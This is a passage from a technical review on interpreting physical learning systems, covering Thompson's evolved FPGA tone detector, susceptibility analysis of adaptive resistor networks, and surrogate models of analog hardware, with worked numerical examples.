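Longer testing would help, but it would be slow. If a single score has a random error of 0.5%, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 98 tests with a cell clamped and 98 without to detect a loss of 0.2%. At five seconds per test, that takes 16 minutes per cell. Thompson finished the job by hand, using several runs of the program as a guide and watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes to see whether a new clamp caused rare spikes.

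This left 32 cells, some of which had no connection to the rest of the circuit. Clamping one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a small delay in the output. Clamping one in the bottom-right corner degraded the circuit severely. The output of that cell's logic function was not connected to anything, but two working connections passed through the cell. In 1997, Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

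### What the logic diagram explained

Layzell (1998) explains in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that circuits like this one are hard to analyse because instruments cannot reach the inner parts of an FPGA, and simulators leave out many of the physical effects that an evolved circuit may use. An earlier circuit of Thompson's, a slow oscillator evolved entirely in simulation, was much easier to explain. Its output was the beat between two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency. Layzell built a test platform out of separate components so that researchers could measure future evolved circuits at any point, but the tone detector already existed on an FPGA.

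For the 1999 analysis, Thompson and Layzell first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops. The diagram was accurate whenever the input was high. Some gates ignore one input when the other has a certain value. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of the other. A high input set off a chain of such gates that broke every loop in A and B, leaving both parts static within 20 nanoseconds. Part C then fed its output back to its input and held its last value, like a memory cell. This loop supplied the circuit's output.

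They next watched the output while varying the input. The output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and it responded correctly even to a single pulse. Within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, it went high if the pulse was short and low if it was long. The length of the low intervals made no difference. The circuit was therefore measuring how long the input stayed high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone.

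But the diagram implied that the circuit was inactive for almost all of that time. Even the shorter pulse lasted 2,500 times longer than the 20 nanoseconds that parts A and B needed to become static.

### The search for hidden activity

Thompson and Layzell looked for activity that the logic diagram might have missed. They monitored the chip's power consumption, which in this type of chip rises when voltages change, and found that it returned to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. Although this sometimes disrupted the circuit, they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was working properly, and those signals were all quiet during the pulse. To catch spikes too short to reach the pin, they built a small detector from two spare cells on the chip, but it found none.

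They then tried to reproduce the circuit elsewhere. A simulation never detected the tones, even when they varied the time delays and stray capacitances over a wide range. A copy built from separate chips, with the same type of gates and similar relative delays, didn't work either. In both, the circuit went quiet during a pulse, as it did on the FPGA. The failures suggest that the timing depended on some property of the original chip that neither version reproduced, although a copy can also fail because of an error in building it.

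The most informative evidence came from the circuit's ancestors. Thompson and Layzell went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's logic function didn't use. The ability to measure time had therefore first appeared through a change that the logic diagram couldn't represent.

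Part A of the final circuit behaved like that ancestor. When the pulse ended, A oscillated in one of two ways, and parts B and C turned the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this second stage in simulation. The delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial, and all the unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to that of interfering with the unconnected cells on the chip.

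They concluded that the unconnected cells fine-tuned the delays. The evidence is indirect, since it relies on a resemblance between a simulation and the chip, but the location of the cells also supports the conclusion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* instead credits "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", which was one of Thompson's early suggestions. The two accounts are partly compatible, because where a cell merely lies next to a wire, some physical coupling between them still has to change the delay.

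### The missing part of the explanation

Thompson and Layzell could not say how part A stored the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating signals, beats between fast oscillations, heating of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged while the rest of the circuit was static.

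A simple calculation shows what this would require. A capacitance C that discharges through a resistance R follows

V(t) = V₀ e^(−t/RC)

If RC is 150 microseconds, 72% of the voltage remains after a 50-microsecond pulse and 4% after a 500-microsecond pulse, so the two are easy to tell apart. With a stray capacitance of 10 femtofarads, R would have to be 15 gigaohms. A leak through a switched-off transistor could plausibly have a resistance of that order, though no designer would put such a resistor in a logic cell.

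The temperature measurements are consistent with a leak. Leakage in silicon generally increases with temperature, so a warm chip would lose its charge sooner, and a short pulse would have the effect of a longer one. The output would then switch at higher frequencies, as Thompson observed. This is weak evidence, however, because gate delays also change with temperature.

Even without this piece, the analysis addressed whether the circuit would keep working over long periods. Some circuits work for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour because of their internal dynamics, and the brief tests used in evolution would not detect this. In the tone detector, every high half-cycle of the input returned all the logic to the same fixed state, at least 1,000 times a second for the two test tones. Thompson and Layzell therefore considered long-term misbehaviour highly unlikely.

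This argument has a gap, because the reset doesn't clear the unknown store of the pulse length, which holds its information while the logic is static. However, they also observed that the circuit still judged a pulse correctly when the input had been low for only 200 nanoseconds beforehand. The store must therefore lose almost all trace of the previous pulse in that time, which makes a slow build-up over many pulses improbable. This doesn't rule out failures caused by ageing or a change in temperature.

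### How far the case applies to neural networks

Thompson and Layzell knew all 1,800 bits exactly and could write them back to the chip without error, which researchers can't do on most analog hardware. They could therefore study the circuit's ancestors by reloading old bit strings on the same chip, which recreated the old circuits. The equivalent for a neural network would be to reload weights saved earlier in training, but in analog memory, programming error might hide a small difference between two stages of training.

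Knowing the FPGA's configuration bits was not enough to explain Thompson's circuit, because they don't specify its delays, leaks or stray capacitances. Similarly, reading every conductance on a crossbar may not be enough to explain its computation if in-place learning has used some other property of the device. But a crossbar constrains learning more than Thompson's FPGA constrained evolution. Its designers intended its currents to follow Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, and researchers can measure how far the currents depart from those laws. Thompson deliberately imposed no structure on his circuit, and its feedback loops could amplify a tiny physical effect into a full change of output.

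The circuit was also small enough for Thompson and Layzell to route its signals to a pin one by one, which would take far longer on a crossbar with a million weights. It came from one run of a genetic algorithm, which selects whole circuits by their scores, whereas most neural networks learn from gradients. The tone detector shows that an automatic search can come to rely on physics that nobody has modelled, but we can't tell from a single evolved circuit how often training does this.

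### Later replications

Research of this kind nearly stopped soon afterwards. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame the manufacturer for discontinuing Thompson's type of chip, which had a publicly documented bit format. Manufacturers kept the formats of later FPGAs secret. In the 2010s, hobbyists reverse-engineered the format of another chip, the Lattice iCE40, and Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve circuits without a clock.

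A hand-designed oscillator ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz on four chips of the same model, a spread of about 6%. A slower oscillator, evolved on one chip, was then copied to three others. Two of the copies produced no measurable output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original's. On the original chip, heating to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. Differences between chips of the same model therefore changed the designed circuit's frequency by a few per cent but could stop the evolved circuit from working, a much stronger dependence on the chip than Thompson found. The comparison used one circuit of each kind.

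Whitley and colleagues had not yet recreated the tone detector, but *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful recreation on an iCE40. Its method can reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as previous approaches. The task also doesn't require a logic chip. *Evolution in Materio*, which covers computing with the physics of materials, describes an evolved device that distinguished 100 Hz from 5 kHz, although not every attempt succeeded. These results show that Thompson's success was not a fluke of one chip. They don't establish how his circuit stored the pulse length, because a different device may store it differently. No later explanation of the original appears to have been published.

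Thompson had proposed reducing device dependence by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, tested a smaller version of this idea in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020). They evolved circuits on a grid of 256 configurable transistors to steer a small robot by camera. In some experiments they required a circuit to work in several areas of the grid, and the resulting circuits did. This requirement should discourage reliance on the peculiarities of one area, though a circuit could still depend on properties that all areas of the same chip share.

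## Reading what a resistor network has learned from its electrical response

Knowing every configuration bit did not explain how Thompson's circuit worked, because the bits did not describe the physics it relied on. Adaptive resistor networks also learn in place, but Ohm's law and Kirchhoff's current law describe their physics. A researcher can apply small currents to a trained network and use the resulting voltages to work out which connections it depends on.

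### How the network computes and learns

An adaptive resistor network consists of nodes joined by resistors with adjustable conductances. An experimenter fixes the voltages of a few input nodes, holds one node at ground (0 volts), and reads the answer from the voltages of the output nodes. The nodes that are not held fixed settle at the voltages that minimise the total power the resistors turn into heat.

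The smallest useful example is a voltage divider. Resistor 1, with a conductance of k₁ = 1 millisiemens (mS), connects the source to the output. Resistor 2, with k₂ = 4 mS, connects the output to ground. With 1 volt on the source and V volts on the output, the power in milliwatts is

P = 1 · (1 − V)² + 4 · V²

This is 0.85 at V = 0.1, 0.80 at V = 0.2 and 0.85 at V = 0.3, so the output settles at 0.2 volts. Kirchhoff's law gives the same answer, because at 0.2 volts resistor 1 brings in 0.8 milliamps and resistor 2 takes away the same amount.

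Coupled learning adjusts the conductances by comparing a free state of the circuit with a pushed one. Suppose the target is 0.3 volts and the training equipment pushes the output from 0.2 to 0.21. The voltage across resistor 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.79, so its square falls by 0.0159, and the rule raises k₁ in proportion. The voltage across resistor 2 rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so its square rises by 0.0041, and the rule lowers k₂ in proportion. Both changes raise the output, and each depends only on the voltage across the resistor being adjusted.

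The updates to k₁ and k₂ are in a ratio of about 4 to 1, the same as the ratio of their effects on the output per unit change in conductance. The output is k₁/(k₁ + k₂) volts. A small increase in k₁ raises it by k₂/(k₁ + k₂)² = 0.16 volts per mS, and a small increase in k₂ lowers it by k₁/(k₁ + k₂)² = 0.04 volts per mS.

### Two curvature matrices

During training, the voltages therefore minimise power for the present conductances, while the learning rule adjusts the conductances to minimise the error on the task. Each quantity has a matrix of second derivatives, called its Hessian, that describes how sharply it rises around its minimum.

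The *cost Hessian* contains the second derivatives of the task error with respect to the conductances. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and its target, and the divider already meets a target of 0.2 volts, the matrix is

| | k₁ | k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.0256 | −0.0064 |
| k₂ | −0.0064 | 0.0016 |

Each entry is the product of two sensitivities, such as 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256. If both conductances rise by the same percentage, the output stays at 0.2 volts and the error at zero, so the curvature in that direction is zero. If k₁ rises while k₂ falls, the error grows quickly. Physicists call directions of high curvature stiff and directions of low curvature soft. The connections with the largest entries in the stiff directions matter most to the task, because small changes to them increase the error most.

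The *physical Hessian* contains the second derivatives of the power with respect to the node voltages. A soft direction of this Hessian is a pattern of voltages that takes little power, so a small current is enough to produce it.

Stern, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Networks Become What They Learn*, found that the stiff directions of the cost Hessian are related to the soft directions of the physical one. For a single task, the stiff curvature grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the softest physical curvature, so halving that physical curvature makes the task error about 16 times as sensitive. A connection's entry in the stiff direction is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage across it in the softest pattern. In the divider, the softest pattern has 0.97 volts at the source for every 0.23 volts at the output. The squared voltages across the resistors are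 then 0.55 and 0.05, which correctly ranks resistor 1 first.

This shortcut quickly fails for more complex tasks, which have several stiff directions. In a follow-up paper, *Microscopic Imprints of Learned Solutions in Tunable Networks*, Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a relation that holds for any number of stiff directions.

### The susceptibility of a connection

If the conductance of connection i rises by a small amount δ while the voltage across it is d, the connection carries an extra current of δ·d. The rest of the network responds as if an external source had drawn this current out at one end of the connection and returned it at the other. The effect on the output therefore depends on how much the output voltage changes when a unit current passes between those two ends.

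Resistor networks are reciprocal, which means that this number can also be measured the other way round. A unit current passed between the ends of the connection changes the output voltage by the same amount that a unit current put in at the output changes the voltage across the connection. If the input is a unit current at node a and the output is the voltage V_b at node b, then

∂V_b/∂k_i = −s_ia · s_ib

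Here s_ia is the voltage across connection i when a unit current enters at node a and leaves at ground. A connection's susceptibility is the list of these voltages for all nodes, and the sum of their squares gives the connection a single score.

In the divider, 1 milliamp put in at the source flows through both resistors, producing 1 volt across resistor 1 and 0.25 volts across resistor 2. The same current put in at the output flows only through resistor 2, producing 0 volts and 0.25 volts. The scores are

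- resistor 1: 1² + 0² = 1
- resistor 2: 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125

These figures omit the constant factor of 2 in Guzman and colleagues' definition. The scores rank the resistors in the same order as the output's sensitivities, 0.16 and 0.04, but the ratio between the scores is 8 to 1, while the ratio between the sensitivities is 4 to 1.

An experimenter could find both scores without knowing the conductances, by injecting the currents and measuring the voltages. She would need a contact at every node and, in a network with 300 nodes, 299 injections to measure every connection. Because of reciprocity, measuring a single connection takes only one injection, in which she passes a unit current between its two ends and reads the voltage at every node.

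Measuring every susceptibility would also reveal the conductances, which are the network's weights. In the divider, the voltages at the source and output are 1.25 and 0.25 for the first injection, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the second. Inverting this 2 by 2 table gives 1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 5 in the second, so k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5 − 1 = 4. The scores add an estimate of which weights matter.

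Noise inflates the scores because squaring a noisy reading adds a positive error on average. If each voltage has a random error of 0.01 volts, 300 squared readings add about 0.03 to every score. The experimenter can remove this bias by taking two separate sets of readings and multiplying matching entries instead of squaring one set.

### What the score leaves out

The score is the square root of the sum of a connection's squared effects on every possible pair of input and output nodes, so it does not depend on which nodes the task uses. A connection can score highly because it would matter to many possible tasks, even if it is irrelevant to the one the network has learned.

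This can happen even in the divider. If a fixed current drives the source instead of a fixed voltage, the output voltage is that current divided by k₂, so k₁ has no effect. But resistor 1 still scores 1 and resistor 2 still scores 0.125. Dead ends cause a larger error. Suppose a resistor of 0.01 mS runs from the output to a node with no other connections. Injecting 1 milliamp at that node would produce 100 volts across the resistor, for a score of 10,000, although cutting the resistor would not change the output.

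A researcher who knows the inputs and outputs can do better by measuring the voltage across each resistor twice. She first measures in normal operation, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 volts in the divider. She then sets the source to 0 volts and puts 1 milliamp in at the output, which produces 0.2 volts across both resistors in the divider. The product of a resistor's two readings is its exact sensitivity, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first resistor and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the second. The dead-end resistor has no voltage across it in normal operation, so this method correctly gives it a sensitivity of zero.

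*Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers* (Dangol, 2026) shows that the update rule for equilibrium propagation has the same form, a product of two voltages across the same connection, one from the input and one from the error at the output. Gradient attribution on analog hardware generally needs a model of the device, but a linear resistor network doesn't, because the circuit itself does the backward calculation.

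### Walls and corridors

The score is calculated without using the task, so experiments are needed to check whether it finds the connections that a trained network relies on. Guzman and colleagues simulated networks of 300 nodes, with a layout taken from tightly packed particles, and trained them by coupled learning. Two networks learned linear regression, in which each output is a fixed weighted sum of two input voltages. A third sorted points into three classes, and a fourth had to produce a voltage difference of 0.5 volts across distant pairs of nodes when the inputs were at 0 and 1 volt.

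After the network was trained on regression with two outputs, its cost Hessian had four stiff directions, one for each weight in the two sums. Their curvatures were more than 100 times larger than the rest. The connections with the largest entries in these directions were mostly those with the highest susceptibility scores, and the other three tasks gave similar results. For all four tasks, between 2 and 10 of the 301 voltage patterns accounted for almost all of the susceptibility.

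The highly susceptible connections consistently conducted less well than their neighbours. Guzman and colleagues mapped the currents and found that these connections blocked the flow in two ways. Some formed walls, with different voltages on each side, and others formed corridors that channelled current to a particular place. In the regression network, one output was about equally far from both inputs but had to depend twice as strongly on the first as on the second. A wall separated it from the second input only.

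Ablation can fail to show that a wall matters. If a connection in a wall has a conductance of 10⁻⁶ and its neighbours have conductances around 1, cutting it changes almost nothing because it was barely conducting. Raising its conductance to 1 would let current through the wall and could ruin the network's performance. A researcher should therefore test a suspected wall by making its connections conduct instead of removing them.

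Guzman and colleagues also trained four networks on the same regression task from different starting conductances. All four performed the task, but their final conductances were very different, much as the simulated crustacean circuits produced the same rhythm from different parameters. In three of the four networks, a connection's conductance did not predict its susceptibility well. In all four, however, the highly susceptible connections had lower conductance than the average of their neighbours. A description in terms of walls and corridors might therefore apply to several networks with different weights.

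This pattern may come from the training method. Guzman and colleagues point out that a network could instead solve such tasks with pipelines (chains of highly conductive connections), but that coupled learning does not generally seem to produce them.

### Conditions for the method

The derivation assumes that training has succeeded. If some error remains, the cost Hessian contains an extra term proportional to that error. The method tolerates some error, as the classification network shows. *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (Guzman, Martins and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this network's final error was about 0.05, with 99% accuracy on the 120 training points and 100% on 30 test points. Its most susceptible connections were still the ones that mattered most. In a network that has failed to learn the task, the extra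 term can be large, and a high score is no longer good evidence that a connection matters.

The susceptibility formula also requires the system to settle by minimising some physical quantity. Resistor networks minimise power and spring networks minimise elastic energy, so the same mathematics covers both with small changes. An amplifier breaks this condition because it passes signals in only one direction. A researcher can test a circuit by putting a current in at node a and reading the voltage at node b, then swapping the two nodes. In the divider, both readings are 0.25 volts. If the readings differ in another circuit, the formula does not apply. It also does not apply to circuits that give their answer before they settle, such as the four coupled oscillators that recognised digits.

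The method usually isn't useful for crossbars either. In an ideal crossbar, the surrounding circuits fix the voltage on every row and hold every column at 0 volts, so no voltages are left to settle and the conductances alone describe the computation.

The last condition is that the network responds close to linearly to small changes. Diodes and transistors respond differently at different voltages, so a researcher would have to apply the usual input, add a small test current, and measure the change in voltage. She can check that the test current is small enough by doubling it and seeing whether the voltage change doubles. The result holds only near that input. The 2024 version adds that a nonlinear network can have several stable states, each with its own susceptibilities, and leaves these to future work.

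Guzman and colleagues describe susceptibility as experimentally measurable, but their evidence that it identifies important connections comes from simulation. Existing laboratory networks could test the method. Experimenters had trained physical networks on similar tasks before Guzman and colleagues ran their simulations, and in 2024 Sam Dillavou and colleagues reported a network of transistors that learned nonlinear tasks without a processor. A circuit built on a board can have a contact at every node, unlike one buried in a chip.

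### Artificial neural networks

Guzman and colleagues claim that such physical insight "does not exist for artificial neural networks" because those networks have no physical landscape. This is true of an ordinary digital network, which computes each layer once and does not settle to an equilibrium, so it has no physical Hessian.

Researchers can calculate exactly how any weight in a digital network affects the task error, and can test their explanations by ablation and patching, so they do not necessarily learn less about how digital networks work. The resistor network's narrower advantage is that researchers can list its important connections without any task data. Conductance was a poor guide to which connections mattered in most of the four resistor networks, and susceptibility did better. Weight size was also a poor guide in Turner and colleagues' language model. Nobody seems to have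 compared the two kinds of network on the same task.

Networks that run in software can also have a physical landscape. Hopfield networks, artificial neural networks that retrieve memories by settling into a minimum of an energy function, normally run on digital computers. Guzman and colleagues list them among the systems in which learning leaves signatures in the soft directions, and the resistor networks they studied were digital simulations. A similar analysis should therefore be possible for artificial networks that settle in this way.

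### What earlier training leaves behind

A susceptibility map describes a network only at the time of measurement, and later training can change the network. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, simulated networks that first learned to output 1 for one input pattern and 0 for another, then learned the reverse. In a typical run, the error on the original task rose from 0.08 to 0.49. Some forgetting was inevitable because no network can produce opposite outputs for the same input.

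The changes were concentrated in a few connections, which is useful for interpretability. Across ten networks, the 10% of connections that changed most accounted for 77% of the total change. Connections that had carried the most current under the old task tended to change the most (correlation 0.89). This seems at first to conflict with the walls that Guzman and colleagues found, where the important connections carry little current.

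The difference may come partly from how Ibrahim represents conductances. Training adjusts a number θ, and each conductance is w = ln(1 + e^θ) plus a tiny constant. A small change in θ changes w by 1 − e^(−w) times as much, which is 0.63 for w = 1 but only 0.01 for w = 0.01. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, so training changes weak connections very little. Coupled learning adjusts conductances directly, so it does not have this bias.

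When Ibrahim retrained a network on its original task, its error fell from 0.34 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 it had reached the first time. This shows that the network could still learn the task, but not that it had kept any trace of the earlier training. One could test for a trace by comparing how quickly the network relearns the task with how quickly a network never trained on it learns it.

A network can learn a second task without losing the first when the tasks use different parts of it. In *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks*, Chatterjee, Guzman and Liu (2025) simulated a network of 256 nodes and 704 connections that learned two tasks in turn. In each task, a voltage difference across one pair of nodes had to produce an equal difference across another pair. With the ordinary training rule, every connection changed, and learning the second task almost completely erased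 the first. They then changed the rule so that each connection changed only when its training signal reached a threshold. At the best threshold, the average error on the two tasks was up to a hundred times lower, and only 15–20% of the connections had changed.

The threshold also makes the network easier to interpret. In a larger network trained on one such task, a crack of connections with almost no conductance split the nodes into two groups, at about +0.5 and −0.5 volts. The crack is a wall in Guzman and colleagues' sense. With a threshold, the connections that changed were concentrated around the crack, so comparing conductances before and after training would give a researcher a short list of connections to study. If several tasks occupied separate regions, each region would be something like the modules with identifiable functions that Kiener and colleagues recommend.

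The error on a single task grows roughly with the square of the threshold. The largest threshold that still allows learning is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between input and output, and a lower threshold lets more connections change. The method also needs spare connections and tasks located in different places, so it would not have helped with Ibrahim's reversed task.

A trained network can also retain a trace of its initial conductances. If every resistor is trainable, multiplying all the initial conductances by the same number does not change what the network learns. For example, conductances of 4 and 16 mS in the divider give the same 0.2 volts as 1 and 4 mS. But if resistor 2 is fixed at 4 mS and only k₁ is multiplied by four, the output becomes 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 volts, so training starts from a different function.

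Dangol measured the effect in 20 simulated circuits, each with 8 nodes and 16 connections. The circuits learned the same task, to almost zero error, from initial conductances that differed only in scale. Dangol then compared their outputs on a grid of test inputs. The outputs differed by a median of 12% when four of the connections were fixed rectifiers, which pass current mainly in one direction, and a single fixed rectifier had as much effect as eight. The median difference was 8% with four fixed ordinary resistors and 0.000003% when every connection was trainable.

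The initial proportions between conductances affect the learned function even when every connection is trainable. In one such circuit, starting from 40 random sets of proportions gave functions that differed from their average by a median of 16%. Changing the learning rule typically changed the function by about 0.1% or less. Dangol's circuits had at most 50 nodes. The size of these effects in real hardware is unknown, but laboratory networks contain fixed components of both kinds.

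Two devices with the same wiring and learning rule can fit the same training examples almost perfectly and still give different answers to new inputs. To explain the difference, a researcher should record the conductances before and after training and note which components the learning rule cannot adjust.

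## Studying a digital model fitted to the device

The susceptibility method requires knowing the laws that a network obeys. Many devices have no complete description of their laws, but researchers can measure how such a device responds to many inputs, fit a digital model to the measurements, and examine the model with ordinary interpretability tools. Engineers call the fitted model a surrogate model or a digital twin. Researchers can read every weight in it, repeat any run exactly, and patch any signal. However, the findings explain the surrogate, and researchers need further evidence before applying them to the device.

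### Physics-aware training

Physics-aware training uses a digital model of a device to train the device rather than to explain it. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Nature* published the final version in 2022. The main demonstration sent laser pulses through a crystal that doubles the frequency of light. One hundred numbers shaped the spectrum of each pulse, some of them data and the rest trainable parameters. A camera read 50 numbers from the spectrum of the light that came out. Sending the result through the crystal again, with new parameters each time, made a five-layer network with about 250 physical parameters, which was trained to tell seven spoken vowels apart.

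To build the surrogate, the team fed the crystal about 10,000 random combinations of data and parameters and recorded the outputs. They trained a digital neural network to predict the outputs and used an automated search to choose its depth and width. To model the noise, they repeated each of many inputs about 40 times, measured how the outputs varied together, and trained a second network to predict this variation for any input.

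Training then proceeded in a loop. The real device computed each layer's output,

y = f_device(x, θ)

where x is the layer's input and θ its parameters. A computer compared the final output with the right answer and worked backwards through the layers, using the surrogate's derivatives in place of the device's:

g_θ = (∂f_surrogate/∂θ)ᵀ g_y

Here g_y measures how the error changes with the layer's output, and g_θ measures how it changes with the parameters. The computer used g_θ to adjust θ, and the next run on the device showed whether this had reduced the error.

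Networks trained this way recognised 93% of the vowels. When the team trained entirely inside the surrogate and then moved the parameters to the device, accuracy reached at most about 40%, even though the surrogate included the noise model and predicted a single pass through the crystal very well. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough reason to trust a surrogate.

Wright and colleagues first explain that the surrogate's errors grow with depth. In their toy example, a real layer computes 2x^1.1 and the surrogate computes 2.01x^1.1. The surrogate is 0.5% off after one layer, 3% off after five and about 30% off after 20. Errors also build up during training, because each update starts from the result of the last one, and they consider this the larger problem.

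The second problem is less of a concern for a researcher who studies a finished network. She can reduce the first by borrowing from the training method, in which the computer evaluates the derivatives at the inputs that each layer actually received from the device. If she records the real signals between layers and gives them to the surrogate one layer at a time, every prediction in the toy example is 0.5% off, however deep the network is. She should also refit the surrogate on data close to the network's final parameters. The team similarly refit its surrogate of a noisy transistor circuit every two passes through the training data, partly because the circuit's response changed over time.

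### Which parts of a surrogate correspond to the device

The surrogate for the laser crystal has hidden layers of 500, 1,000 and 300 units, with about 865,000 weights. Nothing in the crystal corresponds to these units. A sparse autoencoder trained on their activations might find clear features, but those features would describe how the surrogate imitates the crystal. Only the inputs and outputs of each pass have physical counterparts, so researchers can use this surrogate to study how one part of a spectrum affects another, but not what happens inside the crystal.

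The vibrating plate in the same study allowed a more informative surrogate. It was a small titanium plate mounted on a loudspeaker, with a microphone to record the sound. The team began by searching for a suitable neural network, then noticed that the plate responded linearly and replaced the network with a single matrix. Each output is approximately

y_k = Σ_j c_(k−j) x_j

where the sum runs over the present and earlier inputs and the coefficients c describe how the plate's ringing dies away. The ringing lasts about 2 milliseconds, so at 192,000 inputs a second each output mixes roughly the last 384 inputs. Here the surrogate's numbers describe the physics, and explaining the surrogate goes a long way towards explaining the plate.

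The researcher also has to check how much the device contributes to the network's accuracy. When the team replaced the plate with a step that passed its input through unchanged, the remaining digital operations recognised handwritten digits at about chance level, compared with 87% accuracy with the plate. In a hybrid network that combined the laser crystal with digital layers, the digital operations alone reached roughly 90% and the crystal raised this to 97%, so a researcher may not need a surrogate to explain most of what the hybrid does.

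### A surrogate built from a chip's physics

*Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (Filippeschi, Brazzini et al., 2025) starts from known physics instead of a generic neural network. The chip is a 16 by 16 array of memory cells, each storing a weight as trapped electric charge. Each input is a voltage pulse whose length represents a number. A cell passes current while its pulse lasts, and an amplifier at the end of each column adds up the charge this current delivers.

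Two effects distort the multiplication. Stray capacitance between neighbouring rows makes a cell pass less current while the next row is active (crosstalk), and the amplifier cannot hold the column's voltage steady when the total current is large. Both effects depend on which inputs overlap in time, so the surrogate divides each multiplication into intervals during which the set of active rows stays the same. For example, suppose two neighbouring cells pass 20 and 10 nanoamps on their own and receive pulses of 3 and 5 microseconds. An ideal column collects 3 × 20 + 5 × 10 = 110 femtocoulombs. If crosstalk cuts both currents by 5% during the 3 microseconds when both rows are active, the column collects 3 × 30 × 0.95 + 2 × 10 = 105.5 femtocoulombs.

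The team calibrated the model by measuring cells singly and in pairs. The pairs closest together on the chip showed the largest discrepancies. Standard software for calculating stray capacitances had left out an important one because it assumed that a metal layer shielded it completely, so the team had to estimate it separately. The model also deliberately gives all the column amplifiers the median strength, although they differ from one another.

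To test the model, the team estimated the chip's weights from its responses to one set of 4 by 4 pixel digit images, then predicted its outputs for other images. The signal was 32.6 times the size of the error with the ideal formula for a crossbar and 67.1 times with the full surrogate, which therefore had about half the error. The estimated weights also depended on the inputs used to measure them, and weights estimated from digit images best predicted the chip's response to digit images.

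The team then used the surrogate to predict how larger networks would perform on such hardware. Together, the two effects raised the classification error by 1.9 percentage points for a very small network, 14.95 points for LeNet-5, a classic digit recogniser, and 22 points for a larger network on CIFAR-10. Each increase was greater than the sum of the increases from the two effects separately. Retraining with the surrogate in the forward pass and an ideal network in the backward pass removed nearly all of the added error for the smallest network and made the other two more accurate than before the effects were added.

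Filippeschi and colleagues calculated these accuracies with the surrogate instead of running the retrained networks on a chip, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the surrogate. The laser experiment shows how large such errors can be. The retrained weights also compensate for crosstalk, so a researcher can't interpret them as if the chip were ideal.

### Testing a surrogate against the device

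An explanation of the digital model applies to the device only if the two match in the respects the explanation covers. If it is about which inputs the network confuses, their outputs must match. If it is about where the network stores a piece of information, their internal signals must match. If it is about what a component does, the model and the device must respond the same way when someone changes that component.

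**Outputs** of the digital model and the device should agree on each individual input, including inputs not used in the fitting, because two classifiers that are both 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the images. Filippeschi and colleagues compared the ideal network and its retrained analog version image by image, using the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. They found very few images on which only one of the networks was right.

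Read noise limits how closely a digital surrogate can match the device. If the noise has standard deviation σ, two runs on the same input typically differ by √2 σ, and a noiseless surrogate that predicts the average perfectly still typically differs from a single run by σ. In the transistor circuit of Wright and colleagues, repeated runs differed by over 5% of the peak output, so even a perfect surrogate would typically have differed from a single run by over 3.5%.

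**Internal signals** provide a stronger test if the researcher leaves some of them out when fitting the surrogate. She might record 256 channels, fit the surrogate to 200 and see how well it predicts the other 56. If she also fits a linear map between the surrogate's signals and the device's, she should fit it on different inputs from those she tests on, because a flexible enough map can make a poor surrogate look good.

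**Ablations** can separate surrogates that agree on everything else. Imagine a device with two internal signals, a and b, that both always equal the input x. The device's output is a, and b goes nowhere. Three surrogates might use these formulas:

| Surrogate | Formula | Output in normal use | Output with a clamped to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y = a | x | 0 |
| 2 | y = (a + b)/2 | x | x/2 |
| 3 | y = b | x | x |

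All three surrogates match the device's output and both internal signals on every input, so no amount of ordinary data would distinguish them. Clamping a to 0 identifies the first surrogate as the correct one of the three, because the device then outputs 0 and only the first surrogate predicts this.

The researcher should keep some ablations, as well as some inputs, out of the fitting. The held-out ablations should include some that remove several components together, since these can reveal backups that single ablations miss. She should also score the predicted *change* in output. If 90 of 100 clamps do almost nothing, a surrogate that always predicts "no change" is right 90% of the time but useless for finding mechanisms.

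The surrogate's derivatives can be tested in the same way, by nudging one input or parameter of the device and comparing the change in output with the surrogate's prediction. Wright and colleagues rejected nudging as a way to train large networks because it needs a separate run for every input and parameter, but it can be a quick check on a finished network. One pass through the laser crystal has 100 inputs and parameters, and the equipment ran at 200 passes a second, so nudging each of them once takes half a second. Repeating every nudge 1,000 times to average out noise would take about eight minutes.

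### Do the measurements single out one model?

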